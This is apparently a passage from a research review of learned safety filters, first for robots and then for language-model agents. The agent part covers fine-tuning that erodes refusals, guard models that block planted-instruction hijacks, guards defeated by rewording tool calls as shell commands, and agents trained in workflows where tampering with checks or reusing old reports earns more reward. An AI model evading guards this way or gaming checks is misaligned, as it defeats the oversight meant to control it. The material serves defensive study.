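A filter can also err in the opposite direction, by passing unsafe actions. Training pushes the policy toward whichever of the passed actions earn the most reward, so the policy is likely to find a hazardous shortcut if it earns a high reward and the filter misses it. The filter's error rate on random actions can therefore understate its error rate on a trained policy's actions.

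Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In one task the car had to reach a goal among four pillars, and in the other it had to drive fast along a circle inside a square wall. Both filters used the same kind of learned fallback policy and safety value. The first filter checked only the learned value. The second simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could come to a safe stop.

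The simulating filter had no violations in five runs per task. The value-based filter had some, though fewer than CPO or unfiltered SAC. On the goal task, both filters led to about the same return as unfiltered SAC. On the circle task, the simulating filter led to a clearly higher return than the value-based one, which did about as well as unfiltered SAC. The value-based filter's less accurate check therefore reduced safety and, on the circle task, return.

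These results support the theorem in favourable conditions. The simulating filter had access to the simulator in which the car drove, so its predictions were free of the modelling errors that would arise with a real car. The SAC baseline was also constrained, because each violation ended its episode and cut off further reward.

### Turning safety into competence

The theorem covers a single agent in a fixed environment. In a contest, a robot also faces an opponent who adapts to its weaknesses. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to such games with a method called Safety to Competence (S2C).

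In the main experiment, two simulated four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's touchdown line first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. When the robots collide, the one moving faster towards the other is at fault.

S2C first trains a filter without any touchdown reward. A fallback policy learns to keep the robot safe while an adversary tries to make it fail, and a safety critic learns to evaluate actions against that worst case. S2C then trains the task policies behind the filter, partly against earlier versions of themselves. The filter searches for the closest action that the critic accepts and uses the fallback policy if it finds none. The task policy receives no description of the filter and no penalty when the filter corrects its actions. The robot uses the same filter at deployment.

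Wu and colleagues measure a policy's weakness by its exploitability, the gap between the value of the game under perfect play and the policy's payoff against its worst-case opponent. They prove that with perfect filters for both players, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium among safe policies in the original game. If a player could gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game, it could gain from the same switch behind the filter, because the filter leaves safe actions unchanged. The players would then not have been in equilibrium in the filtered game. The guarantee holds only against opponents who also play safely.

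The researchers compared S2C with four methods that train a policy for safety and success together. One ends an episode at each violation, one subtracts a fixed penalty, and the other two are CPO and PPO with an adaptive multiplier. They also tested each of the four with S2C's filter added only at deployment. They trained every method five times. In the table, an arrow shows the effect of adding the filter. The asymmetric game has one attacker and one defender.

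| Method | Win rate, symmetric (%) | Safe episodes, symmetric (%) | Win rate, asymmetric (%) | Safe episodes, asymmetric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 76.5 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 87.9 |
| Early termination | 56.0 → 51.3 | 84.2 → 87.6 | 68.1 → 46.0 | 69.7 → 69.1 |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8 → 53.5 | 75.9 → 89.2 | 51.4 → 41.6 | 68.9 → 76.6 |
| CPO | 37.6 → 40.5 | 65.3 → 84.3 | 22.3 → 30.6 | 46.9 → 71.4 |
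| Adaptive multiplier | 37.2 → 44.6 | 69.1 → 91.5 | 63.0 → 49.5 | 67.6 → 75.7 |

In the symmetric game, adding the filter at deployment made every baseline safer but changed its win rate by at most 7.4 percentage points. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies had not learned to work with the filter and kept proposing actions that it had to correct. The filter hurt performance more in the asymmetric game, where three of the four baselines won less often with it. The early-termination baseline's win rate fell by 22 percentage points, and it became no safer.

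In the symmetric game, S2C also had the highest Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, at 139 compared with 37 for the next best method. Its estimated exploitability was 0.11, compared with 0.54 to 0.75 for the baselines. Ignoring draws, a value of 0.11 means the strongest opponent beat S2C in about 55 or 56 of every 100 games.

That estimate is probably too low, because it considers only opponents from the tournament, and an opponent trained specifically to beat S2C might do better. The comparison also favours S2C, since the baselines faced S2C, the strongest method in the tournament, while S2C's opponents from other methods were weaker. The win rates are therefore better evidence of S2C's strength than the exploitability figures. Even with the filter, about one episode in ten included a violation.

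Wu and colleagues then tested the asymmetric game on a real robot against a human, with ten trials per method in each role. As an attacker, S2C scored seven touchdowns and avoided violations in eight trials. Early termination, the next best method, scored five and avoided violations in six. As a defender, S2C held out until time expired in seven trials, compared with six for early termination. With so few trials, these differences could be due to chance. CPO committed no violations as a defender, but it never stopped the attacker. The real-world trials did not include baselines with an added filter, so the evidence for training behind the filter comes mainly from simulation.

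### The kinds of performance cost

A protective component can lower the final return, slow learning, leave the agent stuck, add computation, or require training of its own. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

**Lower final return** is partly due to the constraint itself. In the simulated quadcopter task, the best unfiltered policy scored 229.0 and the best filtered one 214.1, a difference of 6.5 percent. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because the allowed region was 5 percent smaller than the path the quadcopter had to follow. Measuring how much the filter itself contributed would require the return of the best safe policy, which is rarely known. The loss varies widely between tasks, from a slightly lower score for IR²L on Buttons to a 39 percent loss for Q-Barrier on SafetyHalfCheetah.

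A filter doesn't always slow learning. Action aliasing can weaken the learning signal, and MLIN took longer to evolve in a plane without hazards, but a filter can also keep the agent from wasting experience on failures. With filtering and safe starts, the simulated quadcopter reached a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer interactions. In Oh and colleagues' circle task, the simulating filter sped up learning substantially. It helped less in their goal task, where the direct route was often free of obstacles.

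An average return may not show that an agent sometimes gets stuck. IR²L's agent sometimes could not move when hazards blocked the way to a button. The car's fallback policy learned to stop or turn on the spot near obstacles, which keeps the car safe but makes no progress. If the policy keeps proposing the same forbidden action and the filter always responds by stopping, the agent may stay stuck. Exploration noise can free it during training, but designers often switch that noise off at deployment.

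**Extra computation** depends on the filter and on what else the system has to calculate. The quadcopter's planning filter increased the time per training step from 2.3 to 11.6 milliseconds in a simple simulator, but only from about 14 to 16 milliseconds in a more detailed one. In the simple simulator, the filter reduced the interactions needed to reach a return of 200 by a factor of 2.5, but because each step took five times as long, the total computing time roughly doubled. The same trade could be worthwhile on a physical robot, where each interaction is slow and a crash is expensive. S2C's learned filter ran on the robot's own computer 50 times a second.

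**Training the component** can take more experience than training the policy. Oh and colleagues trained their safety policy for 2 million steps, but the task policies for only 100,000 or 150,000. Even if the filter saved 50,000 steps on every later task, it would take 40 tasks to make up for the 2 million steps. Safer learning on those tasks is a stronger reason to train the filter.

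## Whether one filter protects other tasks, policies and robots

A filter that takes millions of steps to train is easier to justify if designers can reuse it. Four things can change after designers freeze the filter: the reward, the policy whose actions it checks, the robot's body or dynamics, and the hazards or their appearance to the sensors.

### What the filter must already have learned

A new reward doesn't change the correct best-case safety value, but it leads the agent to different states. If an arm only stacked bowls in the middle of a table while its filter was training, the filter has no data on the far edge, where the next job may take place. The filter's estimates have to be accurate in every state the agent visits during the new task. IR²L's instinct network met this requirement when transferred between Safety Gym tasks that all had the same kind of hazard.

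A new policy may propose actions that the old one never chose, even in familiar states, so the filter must have learned where those actions lead. MLIN's instinct had not learned this, and a random policy filtered by it still collided often. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in filters for camera-guided arms. One arm has to pick up a bag without spilling its contents. In earlier methods, the safety critic learns only from the actions of a safety policy, which may never grasp the bag. The critic then has almost no data on the lifting and dragging that the task policy proposes.

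Nakamura and colleagues added data from the task policy to the critic's training, smoothed the measure of danger, and let the filter adjust actions slightly instead of switching to the safety policy. Together, these changes raised the rate of safe task completion on a real arm from 38 to 80 percent. But the extra data come from the policy the filter will protect, so the improvement might not carry over to a different policy.

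When the body or the dynamics change, the same action leads to a different state. The filter then needs training on varied bodies and an input that tells them apart, or it has to adjust its weights, as MESA's critic did for robots with disabled joints. How well the filter transfers also depends on what its critic rates. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) compares two critics. One rates only states and relies on a fixed dynamics model to predict where an action leads, while the other rates the state and action together. The second did better under external pushes and a change of simulator because the fixed model no longer matched the robot's motion. It can still misjudge actions, though, because it learned their effects from the old dynamics.

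Hazards can change in several ways. If a known hazard moves, the filter must rely on its sensors, not on memorised positions. If the hazard looks different, as when a glass door replaces a wall, the filter must have learned features that both share. If a harmless object becomes dangerous without looking any different, such as a pan that has been heated, the filter can't detect the change with an ordinary camera. Someone has to specify the new constraint, as AnySafe's users do with a picture.

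These changes often happen together. A new reward leads to a new policy, which visits new states and may bring the robot near hazards it never approached before.

### One filter for five robots

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *CrossSafe*, trained a single filter on several two-armed robots and then tested it on a robot that was not in its training data. Many robot policies specify only how the gripper should move, and each robot converts that into joint movements. Two arms can therefore move their grippers along the same line while their elbows take different paths, and one elbow may hit a box that the other clears.

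CrossSafe builds on HoloBrain-0, a pretrained robot-control model whose weights stay frozen. HoloBrain-0 turns camera images with depth into vectors that describe patches of the scene, each with a position in space. It also produces one vector for each link, a rigid segment of the arm. CrossSafe adds information that matters for collisions, such as the link's velocity and its position relative to the arm's base. It divides that position by the arm's reach to make values comparable between arms of different lengths. An attention mechanism then relates each link to the scene, based partly on each patch's distance and direction.

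The network applies the same weights to every link, so it can handle arms with different numbers of joints. For a proposed action, the safety critic gives each link $i$ a score $Q_i$ and combines the scores with a soft minimum, in which low scores count most:

$$Q = -T \log \sum_i \exp(-Q_i/T), \qquad T = 0.4 .$$

The critic learns a best-case safety value, $Q$, based on the robot's distance from the obstacle. If $Q$ is negative, a learned safety policy replaces the proposed action with its own joint movements.

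The tests covered five simulated robots and five tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting bread in a basket. Tabbara and colleagues placed a drinks box on the table in each scene. The task policy was a motion planner that ignored the box and replanned after each intervention. Training began with 20 recorded planner episodes for each robot and task pair, then continued for two days with new episodes. The box stood in the planner's path in about 70 percent of training scenes and in every test scene.

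The researchers trained the filter five times, leaving out a different robot each time, and ran 50 test episodes for each of the 25 pairings. Their collision rate is the percentage of episodes in which the arm, or an object it holds, touches the box. It averaged 64.1 percent without the filter, 39.8 percent with the filter on robots from the training data, and 49.8 percent with the filter on held-out robots. The filter lowered the rate in 21 of the 25 pairings with robots from the training data and in 19 of 25 with held-out robots. It intervened on 9.2 percent of steps on the held-out robots.

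The table averages each robot's results over the five tasks:

| Robot | CR, no filter (%) | CR, robot in training (%) | CR, robot held out (%) | Task success, no filter (%) | Task success, robot held out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARX-X5 | 75.2 | 42.5 | 40.0 | 32.8 | 30.0 |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4 | 13.3 | 44.4 | 24.0 | 4.0 |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0 | 57.1 | 60.4 | 40.4 | 45.2 |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2 | 56.9 | 48.4 | 37.2 | 38.8 |
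| Piper | 51.6 | 29.3 | 56.0 | 26.8 | 29.2 |

ARX-X5 is the clearest success, because collisions fell by almost half and the robot completed nearly as many tasks. When Aloha-AgileX was in the training data, it had the lowest CR of all, but its task success fell from 24 to 2.2 percent. It probably avoided the box partly by making little progress on the task. A task counts as a success even if the arm touched the box, so the table doesn't show how often a robot finished without a collision.

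On Piper, the held-out filter raised the mean CR from 51.6 to 56.0 percent. The increase amounts to 11 more episodes with a collision out of 250, too few to show that the filter does harm, but it gave no overall protection either. On Franka-Panda, the improvement was similarly small, with 14 fewer episodes with a collision. Tabbara and colleagues consider this robot the clearest test of transfer, because its arms have seven joints and all the others have six. When they removed the added link features, the geometric attention or both, the CR on the held-out Franka-Panda rose above its unfiltered level, to between 66.4 and 79.2 percent. Both additions therefore seem to help with an unfamiliar arm. However, the four versions of the filter differed by less than 4 percentage points when averaged over all five held-out robots.

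Even with the filter, a held-out robot hit the box in about half of the episodes. The unfamiliar body explains only part of this, since the CR was 39.8 percent on familiar robots. Filters trained and tested on a single robot did little better, at 37.6 percent. The test was hard because a box was always in the way and the planner did not account for it. The critic's warnings may also come too late. Its discount factor is 0.9 and it makes 25 decisions per second, so an outcome one second ahead has a weight of only $0.9^{25} \approx 0.07$. This explanation is a guess, because every version used the same discount factor.

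The remaining collisions on held-out robots were somewhat gentler. In episodes with a collision, the average contact force fell from about 280 to 207 newtons. Tabbara and colleagues report a drop from 179.6 to 102.9 newtons, but their average counts episodes without a collision as zero.

Training on several robots seems to help with new ones. Filters trained on four robots had a CR of 49.8 percent on the fifth, while filters trained on one robot had a CR of 54.4 percent on the other four. But the results varied by about 8 percentage points between training runs, so this is weak evidence.

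The experiments changed only the robot's body and kept the same tasks, type of obstacle and planner as in training. HoloBrain-0's pretraining data may also have included the held-out robots. The filter was too slow for real-time use on the researchers' hardware, where each decision took 73 milliseconds and the control loop allowed 40. The researchers have not yet tested it on a physical robot.

### A filter fitted to one policy

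Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) got much lower failure rates from a filter they trained for one task policy and one object (*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*). Their 16-joint robot hand has to move an object into a series of positions without dropping it. The objects were a lightbulb, a rubber duck, a knife and a wineglass.

The researchers first train the task policy and freeze it. The filter then learns to add a correction $\delta$, called a residual, to each proposed action:

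$$a_f = \operatorname{clip}(a_p + \delta,\, -1,\, 1).$$

It receives the proposed action, the joint positions and the position of the object, but not the goal. At each step before a drop, it earns the reward

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + w\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2/16} .$$

The filter earns a reward of 1 for each step without a correction, and dropping the object ends the episode, so the filter earns nothing more. It therefore learns to keep hold of the object with small corrections. The reward can never be negative, because a filter that lost reward at every step might learn to drop the object quickly.

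The weight $w$ sets how heavily corrections are penalized. If the filter changes all 16 joint commands by 0.5, its reward is 0.89 with $w = 0.5$ and 0.67 with $w = 2$. Chuang and colleagues varied $w$ during training and gave it to the filter as an input, so a user can make the filter more or less cautious without retraining it.

Training the filter takes about 4 hours. Increasing the penalty for drops and retraining the task policy instead takes 28 to 30 hours per object, or 42 for the wineglass. A designer therefore saves about a day each time they avoid retraining, or a day and a half for the wineglass.

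The researchers then tested the real hand on 4,800 goals. One version of the task policy got the object's position from motion-capture cameras around the hand, and the other used a depth camera on the wrist.

| Task policy | Drops, no filter | Drops, filter | Goals reached, no filter | Goals reached, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | 16 | 4 | 95.2% | 91.5% |
| Depth camera | 88 | 46 | 71.8% | 66.7% |

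Each count of drops is out of 1,200 goals. With the depth camera, the wineglass accounted for 40 of the 46 drops that remained. Its estimated position was sometimes far off, which may also have misled the filter. Excluding the wineglass, drops decreased from 37 to 6.

In simulation with the rubber duck, the residual filter also did better than two filters that use a safety critic. It lowered the drop rate from 9.1 to 4.5 percent and still reached 91.3 percent of goals. One critic-based filter, which looks for the closest action its critic accepts, got a similar drop rate only with settings that cut the goals reached to 82.0 percent. The second, which switches to a fallback policy, reached 79.3 percent of goals and had a drop rate of 8.2 percent. Chuang and colleagues suggest that drops are hard to predict, because an object in a firm grip can slip after a barely visible movement of a finger.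 A filter that corrects every action a little doesn't have to predict them.

The filter had mixed results in conditions that differed from its training. When the researchers swung the arm around while the hand turned an object, the object stayed in the hand in 38 of 40 trials with the filter and 32 of 40 without it. But on three longer jobs, which included screwing in a lightbulb and picking up objects from a table, the hand succeeded in 12 of 25 trials with the filter and 18 of 25 without it. The researchers had set $w$ to 1.5 for these jobs, so the filter should have interfered less than in the main test. The trials are few, and the reasons for the failures are unclear.

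All of these tests used the policy that the filter had trained with. Changing the policy would undermine the filter, because its corrections are fitted to the original policy's behavior. Suppose the frozen policy tends to loosen one finger too early, and the filter has learned to add 0.2 to that joint's command to tighten the grip. A retrained policy might already hold the finger tight, and the same correction could then squeeze the object out of the hand. The filter receives the proposed action, so it could in principle withhold the correction. But it was trained only on the frozen policy's proposals with random noise added, and adding noise poorly approximates how a different policy would act.

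Whether the object falls also depends on what the policy does next, so the filter has the same weakness as a frozen critic trained for one policy. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that they train the filter separately for each object and each task policy. Retraining takes 4 hours, which is practical after an occasional update but too slow for a policy that changes all the time.

*FAITH* (2026) keeps training the filter and its safety critic along with the task policy instead of freezing the filter. It keeps earlier unsafe transitions and others near the safety boundary in its training data, which reduces the risk of forgetting, a risk that MESA's critic also faces.

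### Errors in unfamiliar states

A neural network also produces a safety estimate for states unlike any in its training data, and the estimate doesn't show that it is unreliable. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how filters that, like AnySafe, learn inside a world model can produce wrong estimates for such states. They trained a model on images of a simulated car that never entered a forbidden area. The model then predicted that a car driving into the area would jump to a safe place. A filter trained on such predictions learns that driving into the area is harmless.

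Their remedy, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next state. The networks tend to agree on familiar transitions and disagree on unfamiliar ones. If the disagreement $u$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, UNISafe treats the state as a failure, even if it looks safe:

$$\ell_{\text{new}} = \min\{\ell,\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary safety margin, $\kappa$ is a positive constant, and a negative value means failure. Because the filter trains with this combined margin, it learns to turn back before it reaches unfamiliar states. Conformal prediction sets the threshold so that few familiar trajectories exceed it. The resulting guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that the filter detects every unfamiliar state.

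Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, with 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| World model only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |

UNISafe reduced failures by a third compared with the same kind of filter without an uncertainty estimate, but it intervened five times as often. A version whose uncertainty estimate did not separate the networks' lack of knowledge from randomness in the system had slightly fewer failures, at 18 percent, but left 28 percent of episodes unfinished.

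Disagreement between networks doesn't reveal every error, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, added a slippery zone to a simulated driving task. The car moved 1.5 times as fast there as in training, but the networks all kept predicting the old speed, so UNISafe's uncertainty stayed below its threshold until the car crashed.

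Cao and Bansal's own filter measures the error directly. After each step, it compares the predicted state with the one it infers from the new camera image. Recent errors determine a radius $q$, and the filter uses the lowest safety value within that distance of the next predicted state $\hat z$:

$$\bar V(\hat z) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat z\rVert \le q} V(z).$$

Suppose the filter intervenes at values of 0.15 or less, and the predicted state has a value of 0.3. If the predictions have been accurate, the radius is small and the action passes. In the slippery zone, the prediction errors and the radius grow, and the filter intervenes if the larger neighbourhood contains a state with a value of 0.05. At the start of an episode, when there are no errors yet, the filter uses the largest radius allowed, whereas the adaptive shield of Kwon and colleagues applies no margin for its first 100 steps.

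With the car, this filter intervened early enough to avoid the crash. The researchers also replayed, on a real robot arm, recorded movements that had failed to throw a tomato into a bin. When they delayed the camera images, their filter rescued at least twice as many throws as any of the three other filters they tested. UNISafe did well when the arm jerked the tomato out of its dustpan, a movement it flagged as unfamiliar. In a simulated task with the same type of arm, UNISafe had the fewest failures after the researchers disturbed the world model's timing, but it often stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter failed more often but also completed the task more often.

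The theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but it does not limit the number of accidents. With the settings for the real arm, the error may exceed the radius on up to 45 percent of steps, plus an allowance that shrinks as the episode gets longer. This limit holds with a probability of only 75 percent. The theorem also assumes that new trajectories resemble those used to set the maximum radius, which is doubtful after the dynamics change.

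Both teams tested their filters with fixed policies, recorded movements or, in one case, a human operator. A task policy that keeps learning would enter unfamiliar states more often. UNISafe would tend to keep the policy out of these states, including harmless ones that a new task requires. Cao and Bansal's filter would let the policy enter them as long as the predictions stayed accurate, but it can detect an error only after an action has had an unexpected result, which is too late if the first such result is a dropped wineglass.

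## Separate safety components in language-model agents

A language model becomes an agent when software lets it take actions, such as running commands or operating a website. It acts through tool calls, which are short texts that name a tool and give its inputs. Developers first train the model to refuse harmful requests, then often fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of a particular job. The model is the task policy, and fine-tuning can weaken its refusals, much as retraining can weaken a robot's avoidance of hazards.

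Training on harmless data can make an agent more dangerous. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on ordinary demonstrations of web tasks. The model's success on benign web tasks rose from 2.4 to 22.4 percent, but the share of harmful web tasks it carried out also rose, from 23.8 to 61.9 percent, and its refusals fell from 31.8 to 7.9 percent.

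Fine-tuning can also lead an agent to complete more harmful tasks without making it refuse less often. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, refused 12.7 percent of harmful web tasks after fine-tuning, up from 3.2 percent, yet it completed 57.1 percent of them, up from 14.3 percent. An agent that has learned to operate websites can also complete harmful tasks that it used to fail. Preserving the old refusals would do little for such a model, because it rarely refused before fine-tuning.

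Hahm and colleagues also tried a crude fixed component that made every response of a fine-tuned Llama agent begin with "I can't". This reduced the share of harmful web tasks the agent carried out from 76.2 percent to zero, but its success on benign web tasks also fell, from 22.4 to 10.3 percent. Using better opening phrases, found by automatic search, reduced the loss in task performance to about 1.8 percent.

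### Freezing the layers that carry refusal

A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, each of which passes a vector to the next. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the layers where models begin to distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones. At each layer, they measured the distance between the vectors for two harmless questions, and the distance between the vectors for a harmless and a malicious question. The two distances matched in the first few layers, then diverged in the middle of the stack. In the same models before safety training, the distances never diverged.

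To find the exact boundaries, the researchers multiplied the weights of a range of layers by a constant and counted how many of 721 harmless but dangerous-sounding questions the model refused. In Phi-3-mini, reducing the weights of layers 11 to 15 by a fifth cut these refusals from 270 to 149, a larger drop than for any neighbouring range they tried. They then froze the layers they had found and fine-tuned the rest.

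Fine-tuning the whole model on harmless data raised the share of malicious questions it answered by an average of 25.5 percentage points across four models. With the safety layers frozen, the share rose by 3.5 points. Scores on the fine-tuning task and on a general knowledge test hardly changed. Freezing the same proportion of individual neurons barely helped, and *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) notes that freezing single neurons does not generally prevent the loss of safety. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) notes that freezing parameters inherently limits how far a model can adapt. The fine-tuning data here were general question-and-answer examples, so freezing might still reduce performance on tasks that require larger changes to the model.

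Freezing gave less protection as more harmful examples were added to the data. When 50 were added to 1,000 harmless ones, a Llama-2 model answered 7.9 percent of malicious questions with freezing and 26.0 percent without it. When 200 were added, it answered 68.3 percent with freezing and 93.5 percent without it.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) later ran harsher tests in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, freezing a larger block of layers in each of six models, 18 out of 32 in one case. After training on 100 harmful examples, all six almost never refused. Freezing the layers that Li and colleagues had identified preserved refusal no better than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere. Freezing did help against light, accidental contamination. With five harmful examples in a hundred, Llama-3.1-8B still refused 74 to 92 percent of harmful requests, but with 15 it refused only 8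 to 14 percent. Freezing also had a smaller benefit that refusal counts don't measure. A separate classifier judged fewer answers unsafe when the layers were frozen, and many of the answers it accepted contained a legal or ethical warning.

The position of the frozen part explains the failure. Frozen layers in the middle of a model feed into layers that are still learning, and these later layers can learn to ignore the frozen layers' signal even though it remains intact. An instinct network sits between the policy and the environment, so nothing trainable comes after it. *SLDR* (2026) instead repairs a few safety-sensitive layers after fine-tuning, and only under certain conditions.

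Safety layers come from ordinary safety training, not from a procedure that runs across tasks. Both teams tested them on written questions, not on tool use. The main measures Li and colleagues used after fine-tuning also leave out refusals of harmless questions, so how often the models wrongly refuse is unknown.

### Adapters beside an unchanged model

Safety can also go into a small extra network that reads the model's internal vectors without altering its weights. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, built two kinds. One classifies text as safe or unsafe. The other gives its own scores $z_a$ to the possible next words, and the system mixes them with the base model's scores $z_b$:

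$$p = \operatorname{softmax}\big[\lambda z_b + (1-\lambda) z_a\big],$$

where softmax turns scores into probabilities. This is close to the blending rule of an instinct network, with $\lambda$ in the place of the modulation signal $m$. At 1, the base model's output passes unchanged.

Suppose an answer can begin only with "Sure" or "Sorry". The base model scores them 3 and 1, so its answers would begin with "Sorry" 12 percent of the time. The adapter scores them 0 and 4. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixed scores are 1.5 and 2.5, and answers begin with "Sorry" 73 percent of the time.

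The best versions combine the two adapters. If the classifier rates a request as safe, $\lambda$ is 1, and otherwise the second adapter takes over. The researchers tested this on Zephyr-7B, a model without explicit safety training:

| Version | Conversation score (MT-Bench) | Knowledge test (MMLU) | Harmfulness of answers (StrongREJECT, lower is safer) | Safety on JailbreakBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
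| Base model | 7.07 | 51.20 | 0.58 | 15 |
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 6.37 | 45.99 | 0.04 | 66 |
| Small adapter with classifier | 6.89 | 48.69 | 0.04 | 74 |
| Copied last two layers with classifier | 7.07 | 50.15 | 0.11 | 55 |

The small adapter was at least as safe as ordinary safety fine-tuning and lowered the conversation score by 2.5 percent, compared with 10 percent for fine-tuning. The smaller loss came mostly from using the adapter selectively. When it ran on every request, its best setting reduced the harmfulness score by only 45 percent and still lowered the conversation score by 9 percent. The combination adds less than 2 percent to the computation, whereas a separate guard model as large as the base model doubles it.

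Any harmful request that the classifier misses goes to an unprotected model. On four other base models, the same type of classifier rated a random unsafe request above a random safe one 93 or 94 percent of the time. These figures don't give the false-alarm rate at the threshold in use. Krishna and colleagues trained a classifier on a separate dataset for each kind of harm, and their main experiments involve no tool calls.

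They also kept the base model fixed, so they did not test a policy that keeps learning. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal vectors of each original model and applied it unchanged after harmful fine-tuning. The classifier still tended to rank harmful requests above harmless ones, but with its old threshold its accuracy was 60 percent or less in 49 of 72 tests. An adapter that reads the internal vectors of a changing model may therefore need recalibration after every update.

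### Guard models for tool calls

A guard model outside the agent checks each proposed tool call before the software runs it, as a shield checks a robot's action. The guard model doesn't depend on the agent's internal vectors.

Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, start from written policies such as regulations or a company's handbook. A language model extracts rules from these documents and translates them into temporal logic, the language of the earliest shields. When the agent proposes an action, the guard gathers the facts that the relevant rules mention and compares two situations, one in which the agent acts and one in which it doesn't. The probability of each is proportional to

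$$\exp \sum_{r} \theta_r\, \mathbb{I}[\text{rule } r \text{ holds}],$$

where $\theta_r$ is a learned weight and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the rule holds and 0 if not. The action passes if acting is at most slightly less probable than not acting.

For example, suppose a rule with weight 2 requires the user's approval for a public post, and a second rule with weight 1 forbids personal data. The agent proposes a post that contains no personal data, but the user hasn't approved it. Posting satisfies only the second rule, while doing nothing satisfies both, so posting gets a probability of 0.12 and doing nothing gets 0.88, and the guard blocks the post. If the user had approved it, the two probabilities would be equal and the guard would allow the post. Chen and colleagues use weights because some extracted rules may be wrong, and treating every rule as absolute would cause many false alarms.

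In tests on six web environments and three other benchmarks, ShieldAgent recognised 90.1 percent of rule violations and raised false alarms 4.8 percent of the time. The guard can draw on policies written for each platform, so these tests don't measure how well it would protect an agent that uses an unfamiliar tool.

*AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses two copies of an off-the-shelf language model and needs no policy documents or additional training. One copy proposes safety checks for an action. The other carries them out, deletes redundant or wrong ones, and stores the rest in a memory for similar actions later. Before an agent moves a file, for instance, AGrail might check whether the move would overwrite an existing file of the same name. The models' weights stay fixed, but the memory changes during use, so AGrail is only partly frozen.

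With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its underlying model, AGrail stopped every attempt to hijack an operating-system agent through planted instructions, but it also blocked 4.4 percent of harmless actions. If errors were independent, a harmless job of 20 actions would have a 59 percent chance of triggering at least one false alarm.

Luo and colleagues report that AGrail transfers across the tasks of different agents. But *ToolSafe* (2026) reports that, on its benchmark of general tool use, AGrail did substantially worse than TS-Guard, a model trained specifically to judge tool calls, and took about eight times as long per check. However, TS-Guard is the paper's own method, and it also has a weakness.

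*ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) rewrote structured tool calls from benchmarks as equivalent shell commands. On one benchmark, the false-alarm rates of four out of five specialised guards rose by 21 to 47 percentage points, and these guards then blocked between a third and nine tenths of harmless actions. TS-Guard's rate rose by 38 points on the benchmark it came with. The fifth guard, StepGuard, was unaffected. Only the wording of the actions had changed, which corresponds to the same hazard or harmless object looking different to a robot's sensors. A program that translates the commands back into the familiar format removes the problem for these rewritings, but someone has to write a new program for each format.

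A guard can also work without learned judgment. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks each call against a policy written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. On a customer-service benchmark, agents without the guard executed at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something. The guard stopped 1,702 calls. It also stops calls whose effect it can't determine, such as shell commands, so an agent that needs an unfamiliar tool may fail its task even when the call is harmless.

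The agents completed 72.7 percent of their tasks without the guard and 68.9 percent when the guard only denied forbidden calls. When it also explained the denials, they completed 70.9 percent, and the 1.8-point drop from the unguarded rate could be due to chance. The effect varied by model, from a gain of 4.4 points to a loss of 6.5. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the guard passes a call, blocks it or returns corrective feedback, and alerts a person if the agent runs out of retries.

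### Training safety into the policy instead

Alternatively, the policy itself can learn to stay within the rules. Shen (2026) built simulated office workflows for this purpose in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*. Each workflow's instructions state what the agent may do, and the agent can reach its goal within those rules. But the software also lets the agent break them, and at least one violation earns more reward than any permitted course of action. Shen calls a run that earns more reward this way a certified profitable violation.

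Shen trained two policies from Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model. The first received only the task reward, and the second also received a penalty of 1 if the run contained any violation. Complying earns the most reward if the penalty is larger than the difference in task reward between the best forbidden run and the best permitted one. In one workflow, the best permitted run earns 0.87 and a known violation earns 0.91, so a penalty of 0.05 would be enough to make that violation earn less than the best permitted run.

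For the transfer test, both policies trained only on a task called Validation, in which the agent repairs software and publishes up-to-date evidence that it works. The tempting violation is to tamper with the checks or reuse an old report. Shen then tested both policies on Allocation, where the agent divides resources over several periods and must not exceed an authorised total. The violation counts cover 62 runs per policy on new Allocation tasks:

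| | Untrained model | Trained on task reward | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a certified profitable violation | 20 | 28 | 17 |
| Runs with any violation | 39 | 46 | 39 |
| Average work done with wider permission | 0.632 | 0.572 | 0.646 |

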